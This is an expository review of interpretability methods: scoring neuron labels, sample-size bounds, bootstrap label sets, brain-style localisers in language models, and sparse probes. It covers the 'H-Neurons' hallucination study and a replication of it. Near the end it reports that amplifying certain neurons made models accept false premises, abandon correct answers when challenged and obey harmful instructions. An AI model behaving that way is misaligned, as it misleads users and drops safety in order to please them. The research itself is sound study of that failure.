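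The table gives the share of real units for which some of the scores fell. AUROC is the probability that a random input that fits the label activates the neuron more than a random input that doesn't. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on inputs with and without the concept.

| Score | Missing labels | Extra labels | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 98.7% | 0.0% | Fails |
| Recall | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fails |
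| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fails |
| Balanced accuracy | 64.2% | 99.5% | Fails |
| AUROC | 52.8% | 100.0% | Fails |
| Correlation, half top and half random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | Fails |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | Passes |
| Jaccard similarity | 93.6% | 99.8% | Passes |

F1, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve also pass both tests. Rank correlation fails both, and the difference between a neuron's average activation with and without the concept fails the missing labels test. The results for two other scores were inconclusive.

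Most failures occur because the concept is rare. Suppose ten pictures in 10,000 show an otter and a neuron responds to exactly those ten. Removing the otter label from five of them leaves accuracy at 0.9995 and AUROC above 0.999, because nearly all the pictures have no otter and no activation. But the Jaccard similarity falls from 1 to 0.5.

A unit can score high on balanced accuracy or informedness even when its label is much too narrow. This matters for the dispute over object detectors in image networks, where the "airplane" and "Monarch" units did well on both measures.

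The tests also help explain what Huang and colleagues found. Correlation passes them when the inputs are a fair sample, but Bills and colleagues calculated it on a mixture of top and random passages. When Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 inputs from the top 0.2 per cent and 25 random ones, correlation failed the extra labels test, so labels that are too broad could go undetected. The list of contributions to Bills and colleagues' 2023 work credits Leo Gao with first noticing a related problem, that explanations were overly broad.

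Passing both tests is a minimum requirement. As a further check, Oikarinen and colleagues used neurons whose correct label is known, such as those in a classifier's output layer, and measured how well each score ranked correct labels above incorrect ones. Correlation on all inputs did best, averaging 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.81 for Jaccard similarity and 0.66 for correlation on the top-and-random mixture. Output neurons are an easy case, though, because training forces each one to match a class, while a hidden neuron may have no correct label in any list.

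### Testing a label on new pictures

A label may also fit the inputs it was based on but fail on others, so Oikarinen and colleagues advise testing it on a separate set. Studies of concept induction include this test in their procedure. Concept induction, a technique from formal logic, searches for a category that covers one set of examples and excludes another.

Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, applied it to a network that sorts photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens and streets. They ran 1,370 photographs through the network and recorded the activations of 64 neurons in a late layer. For each neuron, some photographs that activated it became the positive examples P, and some that did not became the negative examples N. The photographs came with lists of the objects in them, and the team matched these objects to a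 hierarchy of about two million categories taken from Wikipedia. A program then searched the hierarchy for categories with high coverage:

coverage = (positive examples inside the category + negative examples outside it) / (all examples in P and N)

The best label is still only a hypothesis. To test it, the researchers retrieve new images that fit the label and check statistically whether these activate the neuron. This separates choosing the label from testing it, unlike a score calculated on the original images.

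Coverage is accuracy on the chosen examples. Whether it suffers from the otter problem depends on how evenly the researchers balance P and N. The confirmation step has a different bias. It retrieves images by label, so it measures recall, the share of pictures fitting the label that activate the neuron. If a neuron responds to furniture in general and its label is "bed", new pictures of beds will activate it and the label will look correct. Comparing the beds with other pictures exposes the mistake only if the other pictures include enough chairs and tables. Oikarinen and colleagues found a similar bias towards narrow labels in methods that test a neuron on artificially generated pictures.

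### How many inputs a label needs

Even a good score can lead to the wrong label if the sample is too small. Yan and colleagues studied this with their general formula, in which the label ĉ is the concept in the list C most similar to the neuron f on the probing dataset D. They noticed that finding this label resembles machine learning in reverse, because it means searching for a label that fits a given network rather than a network that fits given labels. The theory of how well a trained network generalises from its sample can therefore be adapted to labels.

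The argument distinguishes the similarity measured on the dataset, sim(f, c; D), from the true similarity, sim(f, c), over the population of inputs the dataset came from. It has three steps.

First, consider a single concept. For many scores, statistical theory gives an error r(δ) that the measured similarity exceeds with a probability of at most δ. The most familiar case is accuracy, for which a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives the following, with n as the number of inputs:

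r(δ) = √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

The second step extends this to the whole list. A long list gives more chances for some wrong label to do well by luck. To allow for this, Yan and colleagues divide the permitted failure probability δ equally among the |C| concepts. The chance that any of them fails is at most the sum of their separate chances, so with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

|sim(f, c; D) − sim(f, c)| ≤ r(δ/|C|) for every concept c in C.

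Finally, the winning label may look better than it is by r, and the truly best label c* may look worse than it is by r. The winner's true similarity is therefore at most 2r below the best available:

sim(f, ĉ) ≥ sim(f, c*) − 2r(δ/|C|)

The error depends heavily on the score. For AUROC, it also depends on ρ, the share of inputs that show the concept:

r(δ) = √( ln(2/δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)n) )

Recall, precision and Jaccard similarity use the formula for accuracy, but n becomes the number of inputs that the score takes into account. For recall, these are the inputs that show the concept. For precision, they are the inputs that activate the neuron, and for Jaccard similarity they are the inputs that do either. (The paper's table of formulas defines these quantities as shares of the dataset, but the formulas work only with counts, as the surrounding text implies.)

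With 10,000 images, 1,000 concepts and 95 per cent confidence, the failure probability per concept is 0.05/1,000, or 0.00005, and ln(2/0.00005) is 10.6. The error bound for accuracy is √(10.6/20,000), or about 0.023. For AUROC on a concept that appears in 0.1 per cent of the images, it is √(10.6/19.98), or about 0.73. Even a measured AUROC of 1 would then guarantee only a true value of at least 0.27, which is useless because guessing gives 0.5. Reducing the bound to 0.05 for a concept that rare would take about 2.1 million images. If the concept appeared in 10 per cent of the images, the bound with 10,000 images would be 0.08.

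The length of the concept list matters much less, because the error depends on the logarithm of that length. Increasing the list from 1,000 to 20,000 concepts raises the error for accuracy from 0.023 to 0.026.

This does not show that accuracy is the best score. Suppose the neuron is "on" for 5 per cent of the images, as in the simulations by Yan and colleagues. The neuron is then on for 500 images while the rare concept appears in ten, which limits the values each score can take.

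| Score | Inputs that count | Error | Possible true values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 10,000 | 0.023 | 0.949 to 0.951 |
| Jaccard similarity | 500 to 510 | 0.10 | 0 to 0.02 |
| Precision | 500 | 0.10 | 0 to 0.02 |
| Recall | 10 | 0.73 | 0 to 1 |
| AUROC | About 10 | 0.73 | 0 to 1 |

A label that matches the neuron on all ten images has an accuracy of 0.951, and one that matches on none has an accuracy of 0.949. An error of 0.023 is more than ten times that difference, so the bound for accuracy cannot distinguish a good rare label from a bad one either. Accuracy converges quickly partly because it is insensitive, which is also why it failed both sanity checks.

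These are worst-case bounds, and actual errors are usually smaller. Yan and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each setting and found that the error shrank in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs, as the theory predicts. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many inputs. For a concept present in 0.1 per cent of inputs, AUROC and recall had much larger errors than the other scores. But when they examined output neurons in ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error in AUROC fell considerably faster than it had in the simulations. With a bound of 0.73, the theory guarantees almost nothing for the rare concept, but AUROC may still be close to its true value.

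Small samples change labels in practice. The same team labelled neurons in ResNet-50 using samples of 100 to 50,000 images. One neuron's labels included "merchandising", "slogan" and "signage", depending on the sample size.

### A set of candidate labels

A single winning label doesn't show this uncertainty, so Yan and colleagues propose reporting a set of labels. They use the bootstrap, which imitates new samples by drawing n inputs at random, with replacement, from a probing dataset of n inputs. They repeat the labelling on K such resamples and count how often each label wins. They then add labels to the set, most frequent first, until the set accounts for a chosen number of the runs. In the main experiment, K was 100 and the threshold was 95 runs.

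On ResNet-50, Network Dissection labelled neurons more consistently across runs than CLIP-Dissect, which finds labels using CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. The most frequent label was chosen in an average of 79.2 per cent of runs with Network Dissection and 66.9 per cent with CLIP-Dissect. Covering 90 per cent of the runs took an average of 2.08 labels with Network Dissection and 3.11 with CLIP-Dissect. CLIP-Dissect also tended to give more abstract labels, such as "fostering" and "bibliographic".

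Yan and colleagues suggest that Network Dissection is more stable because it uses the concept's position in the image. Their results on ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, make this doubtful as a general explanation. On that network, the most frequent label appeared in only 27.8 per cent of runs with Network Dissection, compared with 53.7 per cent with CLIP-Dissect.

Resampling takes little extra compute because the network processes each image only once. For CLIP-Dissect on ConvNeXt, 100 resamples added about 30 per cent to the running time. There is little practical reason to publish a label without checking whether resampling changes it.

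The paper also gives a theorem about how often the set will contain the right label, but this is less secure. The theorem assumes that the right label is on the list and that its true similarity exceeds that of every other label by at least Δ. If every measured similarity is within Δ/2 of its true value, the right label has the highest measured similarity and is selected. Solving r(p/|C|) = Δ/2 for p therefore gives an upper bound on the chance of selecting a wrong label. Yan and colleagues then treat the K runs as independent trials, each with a failure probability of at most p, and use the binomial distribution to calculate how many will fail.

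The runs are not independent, because every resample comes from the same dataset. If that dataset is unrepresentative, nearly all of the runs can give the wrong label at once. Suppose that 5 per cent of possible datasets are so unrepresentative that every resample gives the wrong label, and that the rest always give the right one. Each run then has a 5 per cent chance of failing. If the runs were independent, the chance that all 100 would fail together would be 0.05¹⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. The actual chance is 5 per cent, and drawing more resamples from the same dataset would not reduce it.

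There is also a problem with p, because the bound behind it applies to a fresh sample from the whole population, not a resample. On average, a resample leaves out about 37 per cent of the original inputs and repeats others, so it adds its own sampling error to that of the original sample.

The printed formula also needs correcting. If k of the K runs returned a label in the set, the main text gives the probability that the set contains the right label as at least

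Σ C(K, i) pⁱ (1 − p)^(K−i), summed from i = 0 to K − k − 1,

where C(K, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of K. The last line of the proof has p and 1 − p the other way round. With 100 runs, 95 of them in the set, and p = 0.05, the first version gives 0.44 and the second gives practically zero. Independent runs would in fact justify a figure close to 1, since the set could miss the right label only if at most five of the 100 runs had returned it. So correcting the algebra makes the guarantee stronger, which makes the assumption of independence more important.

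A weaker guarantee is possible because, once the dataset is fixed, the resamples are independent draws from it and the binomial argument applies. The right label then needs a large enough lead to stay ahead despite two errors, one between the population and the dataset and one between the dataset and the resample. If each error is at most a quarter of Δ, the required lead in accuracy in the example above doubles from about 0.046 to 0.092. However many runs there are, the guaranteed probability also cannot exceed the chance that the original dataset was representative, here 95 per cent. For a rare concept, even this weaker guarantee is impossible if the list contains another equally rare concept, because their accuracies differ by at most 0.002.

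The bootstrap set is still a useful test of stability. If a label wins only 28 of 100 runs, other researchers should not expect to get it again from a new sample. If it wins all 100, that is evidence that the choice does not depend on a few particular inputs, but the label could still be wrong.

### When the inputs come from somewhere else

Resampling also cannot show what would happen with a different kind of input. This matters because, as *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) describes, a neuron in the language model BERT can seem to encode one simple concept when it actually encodes something far more complex.

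They call this an illusion and attribute it partly to the geometry of BERT's activation space and partly to the text, since any common collection covers only a narrow range of the sentences people could write. A label that fits one collection may therefore describe only part of what the neuron responds to, and a researcher who used only that collection would have no reason to doubt the label.

The methods above could all miss this problem. A label could have a high correlation on the sentences in one collection, pass a test on new sentences from the same collection and rank first in every bootstrap run. The "true similarity" in Yan and colleagues' bound is the similarity over the population that the probing dataset represents, so the best label for a neuron can differ between two collections, and both labels can be correct.

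Bolukbasi and colleagues found the same effect for linear combinations of neurons, so studying other directions in activation space instead of single neurons does not by itself avoid it. A second team that draws new sentences from the original collection may well confirm a label that would fail on a different kind of text.

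## Selecting units by contrasting two sets of inputs

Labelling methods start with a unit and look for a concept that fits it. A researcher interested in an ability, such as following grammar or working out what other people believe, has to start with the ability and find the units behind it. Neuroscientists use a standard procedure for this problem in brains, called a functional localiser. They record brain activity under two conditions, one that calls on the ability and a matched control that doesn't, and select the regions that respond more strongly to the first.

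Leipold and Moffat (2025), in *Individual-specific precision neuroimaging of learning-related plasticity*, give the example of face-responsive regions, which researchers find by contrasting brain responses to faces with responses to objects. Researchers run this localiser on each person separately because the same functional area can lie in different places in different brains, much as a neuron's index doesn't carry over to a retrained network.

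### From brains to language models

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) applied this method to language models in *The LLM Language Network*. They borrowed the localiser that neuroscientists use to find the brain's language network, a set of regions that respond more to sentences than to lists of non-words. The procedure has five steps.

1. **Record.** The model reads 240 sentences of 12 words each and 240 strings of 12 non-words. A unit is one value in the output of one of the model's layers. A Llama 3 model with 32 layers of 4,096 values therefore has 131,072 units.

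2. **Pool.** Each unit has an activation for every token, but the comparison needs one number per text. For the language localiser, the team used the activation on the last token.

3. **Score.** Each unit gets a Welch t-statistic, which divides the difference between its average activations on the two sets by the standard error of that difference:

   t = (ā_P − ā_N) / √( s_P²/n_P + s_N²/n_N )

Here P is the target set, N is the control set, ā and s² are the mean and variance of the activations, and n is the number of texts.

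4. **Select.** The 1 per cent of units with the highest t-values become the "language network".

5. **Ablate.** The team set these units to zero, tested the model, and compared the damage with that from an equal number of units drawn at random from the rest. They repeated the random draw three times.

Researchers located language units in 18 models and ran ablations on ten of them. With its language units ablated, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating "fool". It still finished the sentence correctly when the same number of random units were ablated instead.

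The team also tried two other localisers from neuroscience. One contrasts hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic to find the "multiple demand" network, which responds to many kinds of mentally demanding tasks. The other targets theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe or want, by contrasting ten stories about a person's false belief with ten about an outdated photograph, map or sign. The table averages the published scores over the ten models in each experiment, though the last two rows use a partly different set of models.

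| Test | Units chosen for | Intact | Chosen 1% ablated | Random 1% ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SyntaxGym (grammar) | Language | 80.8% | 34.4% | 78.0% |
| BLiMP (grammar) | Language | 82.7% | 58.7% | 80.8% |
| GLUE (sentence understanding) | Language | 56.5% | 41.3% | 54.0% |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | Hard arithmetic | 37.5% | 34.3% | 35.7% |
| ToMi (questions about beliefs) | Theory of mind | 64.9% | 60.0% | 60.1% |

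Ablating the language units has a large effect in all ten models, although the number of units needed varies. Ablating 46 units in Gemma-2B reduced its SyntaxGym score from 80 to 38 per cent, while ablating 163 units in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had no effect on that test. For mathematics, the effect differs only slightly from that of ablating random units, and for theory of mind there is no difference on average. AlKhamissi and colleagues describe both results as mixed.

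The random baseline is also rather unstable. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, ablating random units lowered accuracy on false-belief questions from 82 to 47 per cent, while ablating the theory-of-mind units lowered it only to 77 per cent.

### Selection from noise and circular analysis

The fourth step always selects the top 1 per cent of units (1,310 in the Llama model), even if no unit specialises in the ability. Suppose that no unit distinguishes between the two sets and that activations are roughly normally distributed. With 240 texts in each set, the selected units will still have an average t of about 2.7, equivalent to a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation. With ten stories in each set, the average t will be about 3.0 and the difference about 1.35 standard deviations, where anything above 0.8 is conventionally considered a large effect. On new stories, the same units would show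 no difference on average.

When researchers use the same data to select units and to measure the effect, neuroscientists call it circular analysis, or double dipping. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues warned in 2009 that this distorts results even when the effect is real, because selection favours units that noise happened to push in the right direction. In the same year, Edward Vul and colleagues argued that circular analysis explained some implausibly high correlations between brain activity and measures of personality or emotion. Researchers had searched the brain for places where activity correlated with the measure, then reported the correlation in just those places. Matthew Lieberman and colleagues replied that such a search can validly test whether a correlation exists, if the threshold is strict enough for the number of places searched. A strict threshold guards against selecting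 pure noise, but a fair estimate of the effect's size requires new data.

Selecting a fixed 1 per cent of units involves no such threshold. But AlKhamissi and colleagues selected the units on one set of texts and tested the effects of ablating them on separate benchmarks, so their ablation results are not circular in this sense. They also used new sentences and non-words to compare the language units' responses with those of the brain.

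The summary of the other two localisers has a similar problem. The reported specialisation is statistically significant in three of ten models for mathematics and four of ten for theory of mind. These are models in which the chosen units did more damage than random ones. Even if the chosen units were no different from random ones, they would do more damage in some of the ten models by chance, and a test restricted to those models would make chance look like an effect. Testing on a new set of models or questions would be fairer.

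### A wider test of mathematics and theory of mind

Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*. The team, which included two of the four original authors, used the same two localisers on 11 language models and five models that also accept images. The models had 3 to 90 billion parameters, and the team tested them on three benchmarks for each ability. For comparison, it ablated random units, this time with 15 draws, and the 1 per cent of units with the lowest t-values.

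Ablating the top units did not cause a significantly larger drop in accuracy than the controls on any of the six benchmarks. On MATH, ablating the bottom units lowered accuracy significantly more than ablating either the top units or random ones. On all three theory-of-mind benchmarks, ablating the units chosen for arithmetic lowered accuracy more than ablating the units chosen for theory of mind.

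The ranking formula may explain the result for the bottom units. Jamaa and colleagues describe these units as the least involved in the task, but by their formula a unit that responds about equally to both sets of inputs has a t-value near zero and falls in the middle of the ranking. The bottom units have the most negative t-values because they respond more to *easy* arithmetic, and a model could plausibly need them to do mathematics. The result is still evidence against calling the top units the model's mathematics units.

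The damage that the arithmetic units did to theory of mind is harder to explain away. The arithmetic localiser has 100 problems in each set and the theory-of-mind localiser only ten stories, so the theory-of-mind ranking may be noisier. AlKhamissi and colleagues had already suggested that the small number of stories might explain why the theory-of-mind units were more scattered across layers than the others. But even a perfectly reliable ranking would pick out units that respond to the contrast between the two sets, and these may not be the units that support the ability. The hard arithmetic problems use numbers from 100 to 200 and the easy ones numbers from 1 to 20, so a unit that responds to three-digit numbers would rank very high.

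The study does not rule out an effect from the top units. Its statistical tests compared at most 11 models, and only five for the two benchmarks with images, so they could easily have missed a modest difference. It also scored answers by the letter the model generated, whereas the original study compared the probabilities of the answers.

### Grammatical agreement

The method has worked better on grammar, where the two sets can be almost identical. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) used BLiMP, which has 1,000 pairs of sentences for each of 67 grammatical phenomena. Each pair contains a grammatical sentence and a slightly different ungrammatical one, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". For each phenomenon in each of seven models, the team selected the 1 per cent of units whose absolute activation was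 most reliably larger for the grammatical sentences.

To check whether the selection could be repeated, they first split the pairs for each phenomenon in half and selected units separately on each half. Between 63 and 95 per cent of the selected units were the same in both halves, depending on the phenomenon. They then took only grammatical sentences and labelled half of them "ungrammatical" at random. The procedure still selected 1 per cent of units, as it always does, but only 1.03 per cent of those recurred in the other half, almost exactly what chance would give. This check takes little effort and shows whether a localiser has picked up more than noise, so it would be a useful addition to any study that selects a fixed share of units.

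The team selected units to ablate using one half of the pairs and measured accuracy on the other half, which avoids circularity. They also varied the share of units ablated. The table gives the average accuracy loss in percentage points.

| Share of units ablated | Chosen units | Random units | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.34 | 0.97 | 4.37 |
| 1% | 7.61 | 1.68 | 5.93 |
| 5% | 15.17 | 12.72 | 2.45 |

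The chosen units did more damage than random units at every setting. But at 5 per cent, random units did more than four fifths as much damage, so most of the loss depended little on which units the localiser picked. If a study reported only the loss from the chosen units, 5 per cent would look like the strongest result, even though it gives the weakest evidence that the choice of units matters. The models also varied widely at 1 per cent, where Gemma lost 20.9 points on average and DeepSeek lost 0.8.

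Kryvosheieva and colleagues found no significant relationship between how consistently a phenomenon's units recurred and how much ablating them impaired the model. A localiser can therefore return the same units repeatedly even if they matter little to the model's judgements.

Their main conclusion is that different kinds of agreement, such as between subject and verb or between determiner and noun, share units. Sets of units for different kinds of agreement overlapped by 15 to 23 per cent, compared with 6 to 8 per cent for agreement and other grammatical phenomena. As a control, they also selected units by replacing a noun or verb with another of similar length and frequency, which changes the meaning but leaves the grammar intact. These units overlapped with the agreement units by 13 per cent. Because this is somewhat lower than the overlap between kinds of agreement, they infer that the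 agreement units respond mainly to grammar. But it is also higher than the overlap between agreement and other grammatical phenomena, so some of the shared units may respond to any unexpected word. The study did not include a separate ablation of the shared units to test whether several kinds of agreement depend on them.

### Theory of mind with more stories

Ten stories per set may have been too few for theory of mind. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, used 1,400 items, which GPT-5 generated from the materials of earlier brain studies. They also made the 1 per cent a maximum and selected only units that passed a significance test corrected for multiple comparisons. As a control, they ablated an equal number of units, chosen for having t-values closest to zero, which avoids the problem with the bottom units in the previous study.

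They built eight localisers from these items and tested them on 20 models. In each of ten rounds, they chose units using 90 per cent of the items and tested whether those units still distinguished the two conditions on the remaining 10 per cent. The simpler localisers passed in at least eight rounds, while the stricter ones, which required a unit to respond in every pairing of target and control conditions, passed in only five to seven.

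Averaged over all models and localisers, ablating the chosen units reduced accuracy on theory-of-mind tasks more than ablating the control units did. The estimated effect was 0.25 relative to the intact model and 0.06 relative to the control, so ablating the control units produced about three quarters of the reduction. On the log-odds scale that this type of statistical model normally uses, 0.06 amounts to at most 1.5 percentage points.

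Only three of the eight localisers clearly or marginally beat the control. One of them, based on economic games, can use the same story in both conditions and change only the question, from what a player believes to how much money the player has. These conditions match much more closely than a story about a person and a story about a photograph. But another of the three used false beliefs and photographs, so close matching cannot fully explain their success.

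Ablating the units also tended to impair entity tracking, the ability to follow objects and their states through a text. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that theory-of-mind tasks may rely on the same mechanism, in which case the label "theory-of-mind units" is too narrow.

These results are more favourable than those of Jamaa and colleagues but don't contradict them outright. An effect of a point or two could show up in an analysis that pools 20 models and eight localisers but go unnoticed in a comparison of 11 models.

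### What the damage says about a language network

The original language result is far too large for this kind of doubt, but it is unclear what the damage means. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, point out that a unit's activation is seldom zero in normal use. Setting it to zero can put the network in a state it never otherwise encounters, so performance may drop because of that disturbance rather than the loss of the unit's function.

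Comparing with random units only partly answers this objection, because the chosen units' activations may normally be further from zero than those of random units. Kryvosheieva and colleagues repeated their ablations using an average activation instead of zero. Ablating the chosen units still did more damage, but the difference from random units shrank from 5.9 to 2.1 points. In five of the seven models the average was almost zero, so the check hardly differed from the original ablation.

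Hanna and colleagues also object that an ablation can show at most that a model needs certain units, not that those units are sufficient for the task or that the researcher has found all the relevant ones. They instead searched five models for the circuits behind ten tasks, five involving formal competence, such as grammar, and five involving functional competence, such as reasoning and recalling facts. If models had a language network like the brain's, the circuits for formal tasks should have overlapped heavily with one another and little with those for functional tasks, but they overlapped little with either group. A circuit for one formal task performed other formal tasks better than functional ones, so formal tasks may share some mechanisms even without a single set of components.

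The brain's language network is also distinctive in that people with damage confined to it can often still do arithmetic and reason about other minds. In an article for the Swiss university EPFL, Peterse (2025) quotes Martin Schrimpf, who co-wrote the original study, comparing the ablated models to stroke patients. He says that a model without its language units "could probably still work well on everything else", but that the team had not tested this. According to the study, however, a model without these units can't understand its input and so can't perform any task given to it in words. Since a language model receives every task in words, it is very hard to tell by ablation whether the units serve language in particular or everything the model does.

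## Selecting neurons with sparse classifiers: the hallucination neurons case

Functional localisers score each unit separately. A researcher can also train a small classifier, called a probe, on many neurons at once and see which ones it relies on. The probe is sparse if it uses only a few of them. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained sparse probes for over 100 features, such as whether text is in French, in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

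Trying every set of neurons soon becomes impractical, since a layer of 10,000 neurons has about 167 billion sets of three. Researchers therefore use shortcuts. Some rank neurons by the difference between their average activations with and without the feature. Others add an L1 penalty, which pushes most of the probe's weights to exactly zero, and keep the neurons whose weights are not zero. Gurnee and colleagues compared several of these shortcuts.

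They also found that a neuron can score well even if it often activates on something other than the feature it was selected for. A neuron selected for the titles of scientific papers had an F1 score above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. Most of the rest were on section titles, which were too rare among the randomly drawn negative examples to affect the score. They warn that probes can also leave out important neurons that duplicate the ones selected.

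### Two nearly identical neurons

A probe can miss duplicates because of how the L1 penalty works. The probe is usually a logistic regression, which multiplies each neuron's value x_j by a weight θ_j, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Training minimises

prediction error + λ Σ |θ_j|

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each unit of weight costs the same amount, λ, so a neuron keeps a weight of zero unless using it reduces the error by more than it costs.

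Suppose neurons A and B always have the same activation, and the probe needs a total weight of 2 on them. The penalty is 2λ whether A gets all the weight or each neuron gets 1, so any small difference between the neurons can determine which is selected. If B's activations are 1 per cent larger, a weight of 1.98 on B has the same effect as a weight of 2 on A. The probe then gives B all the weight, and the study reports B but not A. If B's advantage came from a few training examples, a probe trained on another sample could select A instead.

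An L2 penalty, λ Σ θ_j², instead keeps both neurons, because it is 4λ when all the weight is on one neuron and 2λ when the weight is split equally. Neither penalty depends on which of the two neurons the language model uses.

### The original H-Neurons study

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) used an L1 probe to look for neurons associated with hallucinations (plausible but false outputs) in six language models. They selected the neurons in five steps.

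1. **Label the answers.** The model answered each question from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge dataset, ten times. The team kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without declining to answer.

2. **Find the claim.** GPT-4o marked the tokens that contained the factual answer, leaving out filler such as "The answer is".

3. **Measure each neuron's contribution.** For neuron j at token t, the score is

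   CETT_j,t = ‖h_t^(j)‖ / ‖h_t‖

Here h_t is the output of the neuron's feed-forward block, h_t^(j) is the part that neuron j adds to it, and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The team averaged the score separately over answer tokens and all other tokens.

4. **Train the probe.** Answer tokens from false responses were the positive examples. Answer tokens from correct responses and all other tokens were the negative examples.

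5. **Select.** The neurons with positive weights became the H-Neurons.

The description has two inconsistencies that would cause problems for a team trying to reproduce the method. The printed formula for the labels assigns 1 to correct answers, the reverse of the text, so a team that followed the formula would select neurons for truthful answers. The paper also defines H-Neurons in one place as neurons with non-zero weights and in another as neurons with positive weights.

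The selected neurons (H-Neurons) made up between 0.01 and 0.35 of every thousand neurons. On new TriviaQA responses, probes using them were right 70.1 to 83.6 per cent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 56.1 to 68.4 per cent for probes using the same number of random neurons. The advantage held on web questions (NQ-Open) and biomedical questions (BioASQ), although the probes had been trained only on TriviaQA. It also held for questions about invented things in five of the six models. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, where accuracy on those questions was 43.1 per cent with the selected neurons and 50.6 per cent with random ones.

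To test for a causal effect, Gao and colleagues multiplied the H-Neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. Larger factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading text, abandon correct answers when challenged and obey harmful instructions. The team concluded that the neurons encode "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth or safety. These behaviours did not increase steadily in every model, and neither the results nor the methods section describes scaling random neurons for comparison. The experiments therefore support the claim that scaling H-Neurons changes the models' behaviour, but give little evidence that scaling other neurons would have a different effect.

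They also applied the probes to the base models, which had not been instruction-tuned, and the probes still detected hallucinations better than chance. They inferred that the neurons emerge during pre-training.

### A replication with five diagnostics

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure on Gemma 3 4B, one of the original six models, and on MedGemma 4B, a medical model from the same family. Unlike Gao and colleagues, they trained a separate probe on each of the three datasets.

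The probes again detected hallucinations. In Gemma, their AUROC was 0.811 on TriviaQA, 0.974 on BioASQ and 0.628 on NQ-Open, compared with 0.5 for guessing. MedGemma scored slightly lower on all three datasets. A second run on NQ-Open gave 0.702, so the figures vary between runs.

Cavus and colleagues report that detection exceeded the original results on TriviaQA and BioASQ, but they compare two different quantities. Their gaps are AUROC minus 0.5, while the original gaps they cite are differences in accuracy between H-Neurons and random neurons. The original gaps also come from the same Gemma model, although Cavus and colleagues attribute them to "a different model family". Balanced accuracy gives a fairer comparison, and by that measure detection replicated at roughly its original strength. With probes trained on TriviaQA, the replication reached 71.2 per cent on TriviaQA (76.9 in the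 original), 78.1 on BioASQ (71.0) and 65.3 on NQ-Open (70.7).

The replication also changed the labelling. Cavus and colleagues call their version stricter because it labels whole responses, but the original also required ten consistent answers. The treatment of refusals probably matters more. Gao and colleagues excluded questions the model declined to answer, while the replication counts refusals as incorrect. A question the model refused ten times would therefore count as a hallucination, so the probe may partly be detecting refusals.

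The five diagnostics ask whether the selected set S is stable and unique.

1. **Correlation with other neurons.** For each selected neuron i, find its strongest correlation with any neuron outside the set: ρ_i^max = max |ρ(i, j)| over all j not in S. The warning threshold is more than about 30 per cent of the selected neurons having a value above 0.7.

2. **Bootstrap stability.** Repeat the selection on at least five resamples of the training data and average the Jaccard similarity over all pairs of resulting sets. The threshold is an average below 0.7.

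3. **L1 against L2.** Retrain with an L2 penalty and let T be the |S| neurons with the largest weights. The threshold is an overlap, |S ∩ T| / |S|, below 50 per cent.

4. **Control neurons.** Multiply the selected neurons' activations by 0, 1 or 2 and compare the effect with that of random neurons from the same layers. This diagnostic has no numerical threshold.

5. **Overlap between datasets and models.** Select neurons separately on each dataset or model and calculate the Jaccard similarity of the sets. The threshold is an average at or near zero.

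The table gives Gemma's results for the first three. The TriviaQA figures come from a separate run that selected ten neurons instead of nine.

| Dataset | Neurons selected | Correlated above 0.7 with another neuron | Bootstrap Jaccard | Also top-ranked under L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

All three datasets cross every threshold. In total, 19 of the 22 selected neurons are closely correlated with a neuron outside the set, and selection between such neurons under an L1 penalty is almost arbitrary.

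But the correlation result needs a baseline. Gemma has 348,160 feed-forward neurons, and Cavus and colleagues do not report how many random neurons correlate above 0.7 with another neuron. If nearly all of them do, this diagnostic would flag any selection. A correlation of 0.7 also means that two neurons share only about half of their variance, so one may be a poor substitute for the other. A direct test of substitution would be to remove the selected neurons, retrain the probe and check whether it still works. Gurnee and colleagues recommend this kind of repeated pruning for finding redundant neurons.

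The neuron selection was partly reproducible across bootstrap resamples. Two sets of ten neurons with a Jaccard similarity of 0.47 share about six, while two random sets would almost never share any. About four of the ten neurons still change when the training data are resampled, though this estimate is rough because there were only five resamples.

The overlap with L2 is low because L2 spreads weight across similar neurons. If 20 nearly identical neurons carry a signal, each gets about a twentieth of the weight and may rank below a lone neuron with a weaker signal. The list therefore depends on the choice of penalty, but the low overlap doesn't show which list is better. Cavus and colleagues describe all their thresholds as empirical guidelines rather than principled limits.

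### What suppressing the neurons changed

Cavus and colleagues conclude that the causal claim also held, with effects "beyond random same-layer baselines". They used 500 questions and five random seeds. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and dataset | Unchanged | H-Neurons suppressed | H-Neurons doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, TriviaQA | 49.6 | 47.2 | 49.0 | 48.2 |
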